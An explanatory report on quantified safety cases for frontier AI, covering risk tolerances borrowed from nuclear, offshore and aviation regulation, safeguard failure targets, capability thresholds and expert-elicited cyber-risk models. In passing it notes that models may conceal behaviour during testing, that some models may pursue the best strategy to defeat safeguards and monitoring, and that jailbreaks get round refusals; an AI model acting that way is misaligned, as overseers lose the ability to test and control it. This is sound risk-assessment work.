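# Quantified safety cases for AI: showing with stated confidence and a safety margin that risk stays below a tolerable level

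## What a safety case is and what the numbers in it mean

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes the case, a reviewer looks for faults in it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to approve the system. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft have used safety cases for decades. Since 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

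A quantified safety case uses numbers in its argument. The developer states in advance how much risk it will accept, its risk tolerance. It then estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after it puts safeguards in place. Safeguards are any measures that lower risk, and safety engineers call them controls. The developer also states how confident it is in the estimate and keeps a safety margin between the estimate and the tolerance to allow for mistakes.

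### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objective defines "safe enough", for example as a ceiling on the yearly probability of a given harm. The arguments are the reasons for thinking that the system meets the objective, the evidence supports those reasons, and the scope is the conditions under which the case holds. A developer that shows only that it ran the recommended tests has not made a safety case, because it must also explain why passing them shows that the system is safe enough. The burden of proof is on the developer, so reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

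Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote a fill-in argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the skill to help attackers. One strand of it concerns finding security flaws in software. In simplified form, that strand has these parts:

| Part | In the example |
| --- | --- |
| Top claim | Deploying the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk |
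| Sub-claim | The model is poor at finding security flaws in real software |
| Argument step | A model that fails a suite of test tasks will also be poor at the real work |
| Assumption | The tasks and the test conditions resemble real conditions |
| Evidence | The model scored no higher on the suite than a cybersecurity apprentice |
| Defeater | The testers failed to draw out the model's full ability |

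A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it holds, undermines a step of the argument.

The developer gets from the top claim to the sub-claim by listing the ways the model could help an attacker and arguing that none poses an unacceptable risk. This step assumes that the list is complete. The developer gets from real software to test tasks by replacing a claim nobody can check with a similar one that testers can. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the two claims are similar enough. Even if the test score is beyond dispute, the step from the score to real attacks may not be, and a reviewer who distrusts the conclusion can identify exactly which step they doubt.

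Developers need to define a safety case's scope carefully because models change after release. The illustrative case in Buhl and colleagues' paper allows for a year of improvement in the prompts and software that people use with the model. Once improvements use up that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

### From Windscale to frontier AI

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe the change as a move from checking compliance to setting goals. The regulator sets the level of safety, and the operator, who knows the plant better, decides how to reach it and must show that it has. The railways followed after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, and offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of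 1988. Regulations of 1992 require offshore operators to produce safety cases. Aviation and defence also use them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case drawn up in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram for such arguments.

This history is limited evidence that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues, who advocate safety cases, concede that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking and that industries adopted them largely because they seemed sensible. A badly run safety case can also become mere paperwork, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft found.

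Work on safety cases for frontier AI grew quickly in 2024. In March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed a quantitative definition, in which developers show that the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe during a deployment is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests frontier models, began a research programme on safety cases the same year. *Safety cases at AISI*, the post that set out the programme, pointed to two developers with versions of the idea in their plans for more capable models. Anthropic had sketched a policy that included "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind had proposed a safety case that would have to be validated by a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

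### What a developer can argue

Clymer and colleagues sort the available arguments by what the developer claims about the model.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. A red team works out how someone might use the model to cause harm and designs test tasks that stand in for the difficult parts. The developer then trains the model on those tasks. If the model still fails, the developer infers that it cannot do the real tasks either. This kind of case needs a measure of the model's ability but no figure for any safeguard.

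In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model may be able to cause the harm but claims that safeguards around it, such as monitoring, prevent this. A quantified case of this kind needs a failure probability, which is the chance that a safeguard fails to stop one serious attempt. Clymer and colleagues assume that some users, and some models, will pursue the best strategy available to them. A failure rate measured on ordinary traffic is therefore of little use, because ordinary users are not trying to get past the safeguards.

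A developer can also argue that the model is able to cause the harm but reliably will not. This is a trustworthiness argument, and it requires an estimate of how rarely the model misbehaves. This is hard to estimate because conditions in use may differ from conditions in testing, and the inputs that trigger a disaster may be so rare that no test includes one. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a borderline case. It is a safeguard because it lowers risk, but Clymer and colleagues count resistance to jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get round a model's refusals) as a form of trustworthy behaviour. The label matters little for the arithmetic, because a developer who relies on refusal training against misuse must still estimate how likely it is to fail, just as they would for an external filter.

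Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on arguments from inability, then control, then trustworthiness as models grow more powerful, and eventually on deference, where trusted AI advisers vouch for other AI systems. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* explains why inability arguments weaken. As a model's test results approach the danger threshold, the argument depends more on whether the tests capture the model's real ability and whether the threshold is in the right place. The developer then has to argue from safeguards as well, and a quantified case depends heavily on the probability that those safeguards fail.

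### Risk inside the claim, confidence in the claim

Suppose a developer claims with 95% confidence that the chance of a certain harm is at most 0.1% a year. The 0.1% is the claimed upper limit on the risk, while the 95% is how strongly the evidence and reasoning justify believing that claim. People easily confuse the two because both are probabilities and both concern safety.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use a weather forecast to distinguish confidence in a claim from the claim itself. A forecaster says that tomorrow will be sunny all day. Her records show that her past forecasts of sun were wrong one time in 20. If that record is a guide to her future performance, she can be 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% is a property of her forecasting method and her reasons, and is separate from any probability within the forecast itself.

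The forecaster gets her 95% by counting how many of her past forecasts were right, but no AI developer has several hundred past safety cases, each marked right or wrong. A developer's 95% therefore has to come from a judgement about the quality of the argument.

The confidence figure can matter more than the risk figure. Suppose, for illustration, that the true risk is 10% a year if the argument for the claim above (at most 0.1% a year with 95% confidence) is wrong. The overall chance of harm is then up to 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6% a year. That is six times the figure in the claim, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Halving the 0.1% would only lower the total to about 0.55%.

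Barrett and colleagues write that a developer can make a very strong claim, such as no cyber risk at all, and accept lower confidence in it. Or it can claim that the probability of damage above a stated size is no more than a stated percentage, and hope to support that with higher confidence. They cite advice from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in safety arguments, that anyone who wants to establish a probability should state it in the claim and build the whole case to justify it. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the industry standard that gives makers of car electronics an easier route by specifying how much rigour a given level of risk requires.

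The test for a quantified safety case is then short to state:

*estimated residual risk + allowance for error < risk tolerance*

The allowance a developer adds to its risk estimate depends on how confident it can be in that estimate, so weaker evidence requires a larger allowance. The safety margin has to be larger than the error it is meant to cover.

Goemans and colleagues instead kept the objective in their template qualitative ("no unacceptable cyber risk"). They argued that nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical threshold for frontier AI, and that tying test scores to one would make the case look more rigorous than it is. Buhl and colleagues also expect early cases to use qualitative objectives, but think later ones should move towards measuring risk directly. The worry Goemans and colleagues raise is reasonable, but it applies to the left-hand side of the test, where risk is estimated,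 and not to the tolerance. A developer can state how much risk it will accept without knowing how risky its model is. If the estimate is poor, the allowance for error should be large. If the allowance alone exceeds the tolerance, the case fails, which is useful because it shows that the estimate is too uncertain to support the case.

### How closely to follow safety engineering

Everyone in this field has borrowed the term "safety case" from safety engineering. They disagree about how much else to borrow.

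Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think AI researchers have dropped most of the safety case method. Clymer, Buhl and their co-authors justify safety cases by their use in dangerous industries, but that justification fails if the AI version omits the techniques those industries rely on. Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI researchers start too late, tending to take a finished model and argue that testing found nothing alarming. Safety engineers begin with a list of hazards (potential sources of harm) and keep working on it through design, operation and retirement. They remove the hazards they can, reduce the others, and record the residual risk for a responsible person to accept or reject. Nobody would accept an argument from testing alone for an aircraft engine, where confidence comes from engineering decisions made throughout the process and testing is one step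 among many. Feakins and colleagues also fault *Safety Cases*, the AI Security Institute's main paper on the subject, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, for splitting the work into separate pieces, such as a case for pretraining alone.

They criticize Goemans and colleagues' template for basing the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The criticism is fair. The evidence concerns monitoring for new kinds of attack and responding to them, so it could support a claim that the developer would notice and act, which is much weaker than a claim of no risk.

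The BIG argument, which also comes from York and shares an author with that paper, proposes a "balanced, integrated and grounded" safety case. Habli and colleagues hold that safety depends on context, because a model causes harm only when a user with a motive and resources exploits it, or when a hospital or vehicle acts on its output. They want one connected case that runs from ethical trade-offs, through the whole system, down to the model. In one of their examples, a machine-learning system for treating sepsis recommended abrupt changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, against 3% for clinicians. The researchers traced this hazard to the training objective, changed the objective and some of the inputs, and reduced the figure to 8%. A general test of the model's abilities would not have given anyone a reason to look for this hazard. Habli and colleagues accept, however,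 that some capabilities, such as concealing behaviour during testing, are a concern in any context.

The AI Security Institute chose a looser approach, mainly because of the state of the science. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to write a robust argument that a frontier system is safe, so nobody can write a full and correct safety case. They list quantifying confidence among the open problems. The Institute therefore writes "sketches", which are best guesses at how the argument for a particular system might run, and "templates", which are rough arguments for others to fill in. A sketch may assume the results of experiments that no one has done, which helps researchers see which experiments to do. Detailed guesses are also easier to criticise than vague ones. The Institute was unsure how much of the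 formal notation suits AI, and expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments whatever the format.

York's approach to hazards is the better one for a quantified case, because residual risk is a total over everything that could go wrong, and a hazard that nobody listed counts as zero in that total. York offers less on the numbers themselves. Feakins and colleagues expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to work poorly for systems as uncertain as frontier AI. Habli and colleagues would prefer designing for safety from the start, but they admit that this is perhaps one of the hardest goals to reach given how developers build these models.

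A hospital or bank that builds on a general-purpose model could write York's kind of case far more easily if the developer supplied a safety case for the model as a component. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers do not currently make such safety cases available.

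## Setting a tolerable level of risk and a target for the safeguard

A quantified safety case compares an estimate of residual risk with a risk tolerance, so someone has to choose the tolerance first. Regulators of older industries have done this many times. An AI developer can learn from how they reached their figures, although it cannot simply copy them. It can also use the same arithmetic to turn a tolerance into a requirement for a particular safeguard.

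### How other industries choose a number

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, sorts risks into three bands. Above an upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below a lower limit it is broadly acceptable, and HSE would not usually ask for more. A risk between the limits is tolerable as long as whoever creates it keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable", a rule known as ALARP. These are the limits for deaths in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001):

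| Event | Limit per year | Meaning of the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death of a given worker | 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable above it |
| Death of a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable above it |
| Death of a given person in either group | 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable below it |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable above it |

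HSE calls these figures guidelines and concedes that the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". One reason is that most industries do much better. In 1999/2000 about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. Another is that public concern often rules out a risk before it reaches the limit. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were putting tenants at risk to avoid paying for simple safety checks.

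The figure for accidents that kill 50 or more came from a political decision. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living near the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, and ministers judged the risk remaining after improvements to be just tolerable. HSE then applied that level to other major sites. It warns that the criterion may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam.

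The ALARP rule is based on a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Whoever creates a risk must weigh it against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. No formula covers the cases in between, but HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors started from the position that costs may reach three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times the benefits for high risks to the public.

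When a new technology has no established good practice of its own, HSE expects a company to follow whatever good practice does apply, then keep adding measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards and since withdrawn, reduced the rule to two questions for the operator: what more can I do to reduce the risks, and why have I not done it?

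Aviation regulators measure risk per hour of flight. The European advisory document *AMJ 25.1309* explains the origin of their best-known limit. Faults in aircraft systems accounted for about 10% of serious accidents, and the drafters thought it reasonable that new designs should do no worse. That gave a ceiling of one serious accident from system faults per 10 million flight hours. Engineers can check an aircraft against this ceiling only after analysing all its systems together, so the drafters assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 potential faults that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely. Dividing the ceiling by 100 allows each of these faults to occur at most once per billion flight hours, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains.

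Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed thresholds across several industries and found that most regulators appear to have copied them from one another. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. This agreement is weak evidence that the number is right, since copying would produce it even if the number were wrong. Regulators have agreed less on accidents that kill 1,000 people, for which the acceptable frequency ranges from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion.

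### From a tolerance to a target

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer will tolerate a 0.1% chance a year that people misuse its model to cause a certain catastrophe. It expects 10 serious attempts a year, each with a 0.2% chance of causing the harm if no safeguard exists. The unmitigated risk is then about 2% a year. The developer finds its target by division:

*permitted failure probability = risk tolerance ÷ unmitigated risk = 0.1% ÷ 2% = 5%*

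The safeguard may fail on at most 5% of attempts, so it has to reduce the risk twentyfold. The forward calculation confirms this. With 10 attempts a year and a 5% failure probability, one attempt gets through every two years on average. Each attempt that gets through has a 0.2% chance of causing the harm, which gives a risk of 0.1% a year.

The division is valid only if the safeguard stops dangerous attempts as reliably as it stops the rest. If one skilled attacker accounts for the whole 2% and the other nine have no chance of success, a safeguard that stops only those nine has stopped 90% of attempts but removed none of the risk. The 5% therefore has to hold for the attackers who account for most of the risk.

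The safeguard's target also depends directly on the tolerance. If the catastrophe would kill 50 or more people and the developer borrowed HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000, its tolerance would be 0.02% a year and the safeguard could fail on only 1% of attempts. The example's tolerance of 0.1% is a far larger risk than HSE's limit for workers, although both are 1 in 1,000, because HSE's limit is the chance that one particular worker dies and the example's is the chance of a disaster that kills many people.

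Process engineers do the same division when they specify an automatic shutdown system for a chemical plant. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, they then assign the result to one of four safety integrity levels. For a safeguard that has to act no more than once a year, the levels are:

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed | Reduction in risk |
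| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A 5% failure probability falls in level 1, the least demanding, but this comparison gives only a rough sense of scale. The safeguard in the example faces about ten attempts a year, and engineers rate equipment that has to act that often by dangerous failures per hour instead. More importantly, the figures in the standard apply to random hardware faults. Engineers cannot put a dependable failure rate on design flaws, including software errors, so they deal with them by following prescribed development methods. A jailbreak exploits something closer to a design flaw, so an AI developer does not achieve level 1 just by measuring a 5% failure rate.

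Even after reaching the target, the developer would still have duties under ALARP. For example, it would have to add a cheap extra filter if that could cut the failure probability from 5% to 2%. The 5% target includes no safety margin, so a developer that wants one has to aim lower from the start.

### Sharing one tolerance among several threats

The example so far allots the whole 0.1% tolerance to one threat. If that tolerance has to cover four threats, an equal split leaves 0.025% for each. The threat in the example still carries an unmitigated risk of 2%, so its safeguard can now fail on at most 1.25% of attempts, an 80-fold reduction in risk.

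The developer doesn't have to split the tolerance equally. If the other three threats added up to only 0.02% a year without safeguards, it could leave them that way and give the remaining 0.08% to the threat in the example, whose safeguard could then fail on 4% of attempts. US regulators of rocket launches moved towards this kind of flexibility. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total is about the same, but an operator can now accept more of one danger in return for less of another.

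A developer that uses separate limits has to make each one stricter than the limit it would accept for the total. It also has to allow for threats missing from its list. The aviation drafters guessed at 100 serious faults for aircraft, which engineers had studied for decades. AI developers have much less experience, and would be wise to reserve part of the tolerable risk for unlisted threats.

The period over which risk is measured also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months may suit companies' planning, but point out that building a biological weapon can take several years, so a one-year window could miss the harm. The number of developers matters too. If five companies each accept a 0.1% chance a year of causing the same catastrophe, the public faces a chance of about 0.5% a year.

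*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers' safety frameworks tend to judge each risk separately and often do not explain how to judge the total. Traditional methods of adding up risks include a weighted sum and a rule that lets an organisation accept more risk in one place if it has reduced risk by at least as much elsewhere. Both are hard to apply to risks as different as financial loss, deaths and discrimination. A numerical tolerance is easiest to defend when it covers harms measured in the same unit, such as disasters that would kill more than a stated number of people, while other harms need separate criteria.

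### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI developers have mostly set capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Koessler and colleagues propose deriving these from a risk threshold, their term for a risk tolerance. A developer or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then maps how a model could lead to the harm. It then works out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold and the safeguards that would bring the risk back below it.

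The invented example shows how this would work. Keep the tolerance at 0.1% and the number of attempts at 10 a year, and let the model's ability to help an attacker vary:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds without a safeguard | Unmitigated risk per year | Permitted failure probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% (no safeguard needed) |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 20% |
| 0.2% (the example) | 2% | 5% |
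| 1% | about 10% | about 1% |

The developer should set the capability threshold at the point where a model would give each attempt a 0.01% chance of success. Beyond that point, the developer needs a safeguard that improves as the model becomes more capable.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) pairs an indicator of risk, such as a score on a test of dangerous abilities, with an indicator of how strong the safeguards are. The developer sets a threshold for each, chosen so that if a model reaches the risk threshold, safeguards that reach theirs keep the risk below the tolerable level. Staff can then measure the two indicators instead of estimating the risk afresh for each decision. The pairing is only as reliable as the estimates behind it, though, because someone still has to work out what a given test score implies about an attacker's chance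 of success.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a risk threshold should inform a decision about a model without settling it, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Exceeding the threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, for instance, or to run further tests. This is sensible advice for a developer with a poor estimate. However, they also say that one benefit of naming a limit in advance is that the company will find it harder to argue afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, and this benefit shrinks the more freely the company can override the limit.

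European rules leave developers a lot of freedom. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) is part of a voluntary code that companies with the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it must describe and justify its criteria for accepting a risk, including a set of risk tiers. It must also outline the safeguards for each tier and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. Under Measure 4.1, the company must allow a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

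The tiers somewhat resemble HSE's bands, but each company sets its own boundaries. Ziosi and colleagues note that the code accepts qualitative estimates of risk, such as "moderate" or "critical". A company could therefore comply with this part of the code without publishing a figure usable in the division above.

### Who may set the number

In most dangerous industries, the company that creates a risk does not decide how much of it the public should bear. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Federal Aviation Administration, not airlines or manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in US aviation. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds for AI, because the harm would fall mainly on people outside the company.

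Because developers know their models best, they should help estimate the risk, but that knowledge doesn't justify letting them decide how much danger the public should accept. The estimate also requires intelligence that governments hold on who might attempt an attack and how capable they are.

A better argument is that somebody has to choose a tolerable level of risk now. Every company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it names one, and Koessler and colleagues encourage developers to experiment with thresholds without waiting for regulators. A regulator would also need considerable expertise to check a company's figures. Developers should therefore publish and explain provisional tolerances, on the understanding that a public body will replace these figures. Outsiders can then criticise a specific figure, such as 0.1%, as too high.

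Britain made its standards for tolerable nuclear risk public. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that HSE publish an account of the risks it tolerated. In 1988 HSE published a document that compared nuclear risks with others and stated the standards it applied, although some people thought that public discussion would only provoke objections. ONR, the UK's present nuclear regulator, still treats the tolerability of risk as central to its decisions. For AI, Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to seek public input, for example through panels that represent different groups.

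### Whether a capability threshold can stand in for a risk figure

Koessler and colleagues would have companies base most of their decisions on capability thresholds for now, because testers can measure what a model can do with much less uncertainty than anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability threshold mostly captures whether a harm is possible, and often neglects other factors that affect its likelihood, such as how many people want to cause it. Developers also find it hard to justify a particular strength of safeguard when the threshold isn't linked to a concrete scenario of harm. In the invented example, if serious attempts rise from 10 a year to 40 while the model stays the same, the model crosses no new capability threshold. But the unmitigated risk rises to about 8% a year, and a safeguard that fails on 5% of attempts leaves a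 residual risk of about 0.4% a year, four times the tolerance.

A company that sets thresholds without any risk figure may also set its threshold for cyberattacks at a point where the risk is ten times higher than at its threshold for biological weapons, and never find out. Some harms may not show up in tests of ability at all. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of risks to fundamental rights.

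Despite these objections, capability thresholds can still serve as a trigger for action. But a developer should derive each threshold from a stated tolerable level of risk, publish the assumptions it used, such as the number of attempts, and recalculate the threshold when those assumptions change. Without a stated tolerance, the developer cannot calculate how often a safeguard may fail, and so cannot show that the safeguard is good enough.

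### Absolute risk and marginal risk

People would carry out cyberattacks even without AI. For risks like this, Koessler and colleagues think a threshold should usually refer to marginal risk, meaning the risk that the model adds to some baseline. They recommend stating this added risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase adds many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

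Dividing the tolerable risk by the unmitigated risk works only if the unmitigated risk is marginal, meaning that it is measured against a world without the model. A safeguard can remove only the risk that the model adds. If part of the 2% in the invented example came from attackers who would have succeeded without the model, even a perfect safeguard would not remove that part.

Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models as the baseline for comparison. They warn that a moving baseline can produce a "boiling frog" effect, where the total risk keeps growing unnoticed. If each new model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk and the developer compares it only with the one before, every release looks acceptable, but after ten releases the yearly risk has risen by one percentage point.

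Comparing a model with competitors' models creates a different problem. A developer could argue that its model adds almost no risk because a rival already offers the same abilities without safeguards. This may well be true, and strict safeguards on one model achieve less if attackers can switch to another. But the rival can use the same argument. Koessler and colleagues fear that each company would then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

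European transport regulators use a similar comparison, requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. This works reasonably well in an industry whose existing systems are already acceptably safe. Nobody has established that current frontier AI models are acceptably safe, so comparing a new model with them cannot show that it is safe enough. A developer can avoid the moving baseline by choosing a fixed one, such as the level of risk before general-purpose AI models became widely available, and counting all the risk its models have added since then against a single tolerance. To limit the total risk from all developers, a regulator would have to set a tolerance for the whole industry and divide it among them.

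## Estimating the risk that remains

A developer that tolerates a risk of 0.1% a year still has to estimate the risk its model poses. There is no record of AI catastrophes to draw on, so the developer has to build the estimate from smaller pieces. Nuclear engineers first did this on a large scale in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) builds on that study but warns that its methods need a lot of adapting for AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, while a general-purpose model can contribute to harm in ways nobody has thought of.

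### From an attacker to a yearly risk

The developer first names the attacker and the harm, because nobody can put a probability on something as vague as "misuse". In the invented example, suppose that small groups without specialist training try to cause one particular catastrophe. The developer splits the path to that harm into steps. It then estimates the chance of success at each step, first for attackers without the model and then for attackers who can use it with no safeguards. All the figures in this table are invented:

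| | Without the model | With the unprotected model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious attempts per year | 5 | 10 |
| Chance of forming a workable plan | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of obtaining the means, given a plan | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance of carrying out the attack, given the means | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Chance of the catastrophe per year | 0.005% | about 2% |

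The chance that one attempt succeeds is the product of the three chances above it, because each one assumes that the attacker has completed the earlier steps. If an expert instead estimated the chance that an average attacker carries out the attack, including those who never obtain the means, the product would be too low.

An attacker can complete some steps by more than one route. If the attacker can try two independent routes that each work 20% of the time, the chance of completing the step is 36% (20% + 20% − 4%). If there is time to try only one, the chance is 20%.

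The model raises the yearly risk 400-fold, and a factor of 100 of that comes from the second step. A developer with limited resources should therefore concentrate its safeguards on requests that would help people obtain the means.

The example doesn't include a separate figure for severity because it considers a fixed kind of catastrophe that either happens or doesn't. Many risk models instead multiply the yearly likelihood of a successful attack by the average harm it would cause, which gives the expected harm per year. If this catastrophe killed 1,000 people on average, the expected toll would be 20 deaths a year. Expected harm makes threats easier to compare, but a hazard that reliably killed 20 people every year would get the same score. A developer who defines tolerable risk as a probability of catastrophe therefore has to keep that probability as a separate figure.

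### Turning guesses into a distribution

Every figure in the table is a best guess. To see how wrong the final estimate might be, the developer replaces each guess with a range of plausible values and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values and records the result, thousands of times.

In the invented example, suppose the results average 2% a year and one in 20 is above 6%. The developer needs this 95th percentile to decide on a safety margin. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for products of uncertain quantities, half of them are below about 1.3%, and a few very bad results pull the mean up to 2%. A developer that multiplied the most likely values together would therefore get a figure below the mean.

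The simulation can still give the wrong risk if it draws each value separately when the real values are linked. Suppose two steps each have either a 5% or a 15% chance of success, and the developer considers both equally likely. If the two chances are unrelated, their product averages 1%. If they are always both low or both high, the average rises to 1.25%, and the worst combination, 15% at both steps, comes up half the time instead of a quarter. Such links are likely in practice, because a model that is better than expected at one step will probably be better than expected at the next.

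Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent and that this assumption is "rarely justified". Correcting it is laborious because modelers must consider how each pair of inputs is related, and the number of pairs grows from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten inputs.

### Asking experts

According to Jackson and colleagues, a developer can base its inputs on tests of the model, records of past incidents, and expert judgement. Tests, like capability thresholds, provide little information about likelihood. Incident records are incomplete and seldom show how much AI contributed. Attacks carried out without AI, which a developer needs for the left-hand column of the table, are also becoming harder to find.

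Most inputs therefore come at least partly from experts. Expert elicitation is a structured way to obtain probabilities from people when data are lacking, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it for power plants. The AI studies follow a version called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first answer alone, then compare their reasons, then answer again. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the organisers average the final answers, which may still differ. In the full protocol, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. The protocol's designers intended this to curb overconfidence.

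Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the procedure on a single step, in which a criminal group that has got into a large company's systems has to develop malware and install it. Forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The researchers picked five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The fastest human teams had taken seven minutes on the easiest of these tasks and five and a half hours on the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI model could reliably solve.

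The estimated chance was 30–35% with the models of late 2024 and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If nothing else in the scenario changed, the higher range would multiply the risk of the whole attack by 1.6 to 2.6.

These figures come from only five experts. The researchers invited 20, of whom seven answered all the questions, and then dropped two who had misread them. The experts had 15 minutes for each task and saw the tasks in order of difficulty, which some said raised their answers slightly. They also kept asking for details the scenario left out, such as how good the company's defences were and how long the criminals had.

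The experts worked in two groups, which came to different conclusions. On the second task, the final answers in one group ran from 35% to 45%, while everyone in the other said 27% or 28%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solved hard problems would help them a lot. The second thought that tidy exercises are weak evidence about real malware development, where many problems have to be solved together. Because members of each group had heard one another's arguments, their answers are closer to two independent opinions than to seven.

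Murray and colleagues conclude that more exercises of the same kind would not resolve the question, because the experts disagreed about what success in an exercise means for a real attack. They recommend uplift studies, which directly measure how much better people do a task with a model's help.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

Later the same year, SaferAI, the non-profit behind that pilot, extended the method to whole attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, ranging from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to spying by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage in dollars. The researchers took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do.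 They estimated the risk without AI from published data and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert checked each baseline.

Estimating the effect of AI took much more work. For the scenario of ransomware attacks on small firms, the researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The scenario has ten inputs and the study used five levels of AI ability, so a full round required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), has experts do the two rounds in their own time over a longer period, because a risk model often has tens of inputs.

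SaferAI could not repeat this for all nine scenarios, so in the other eight a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible ones.

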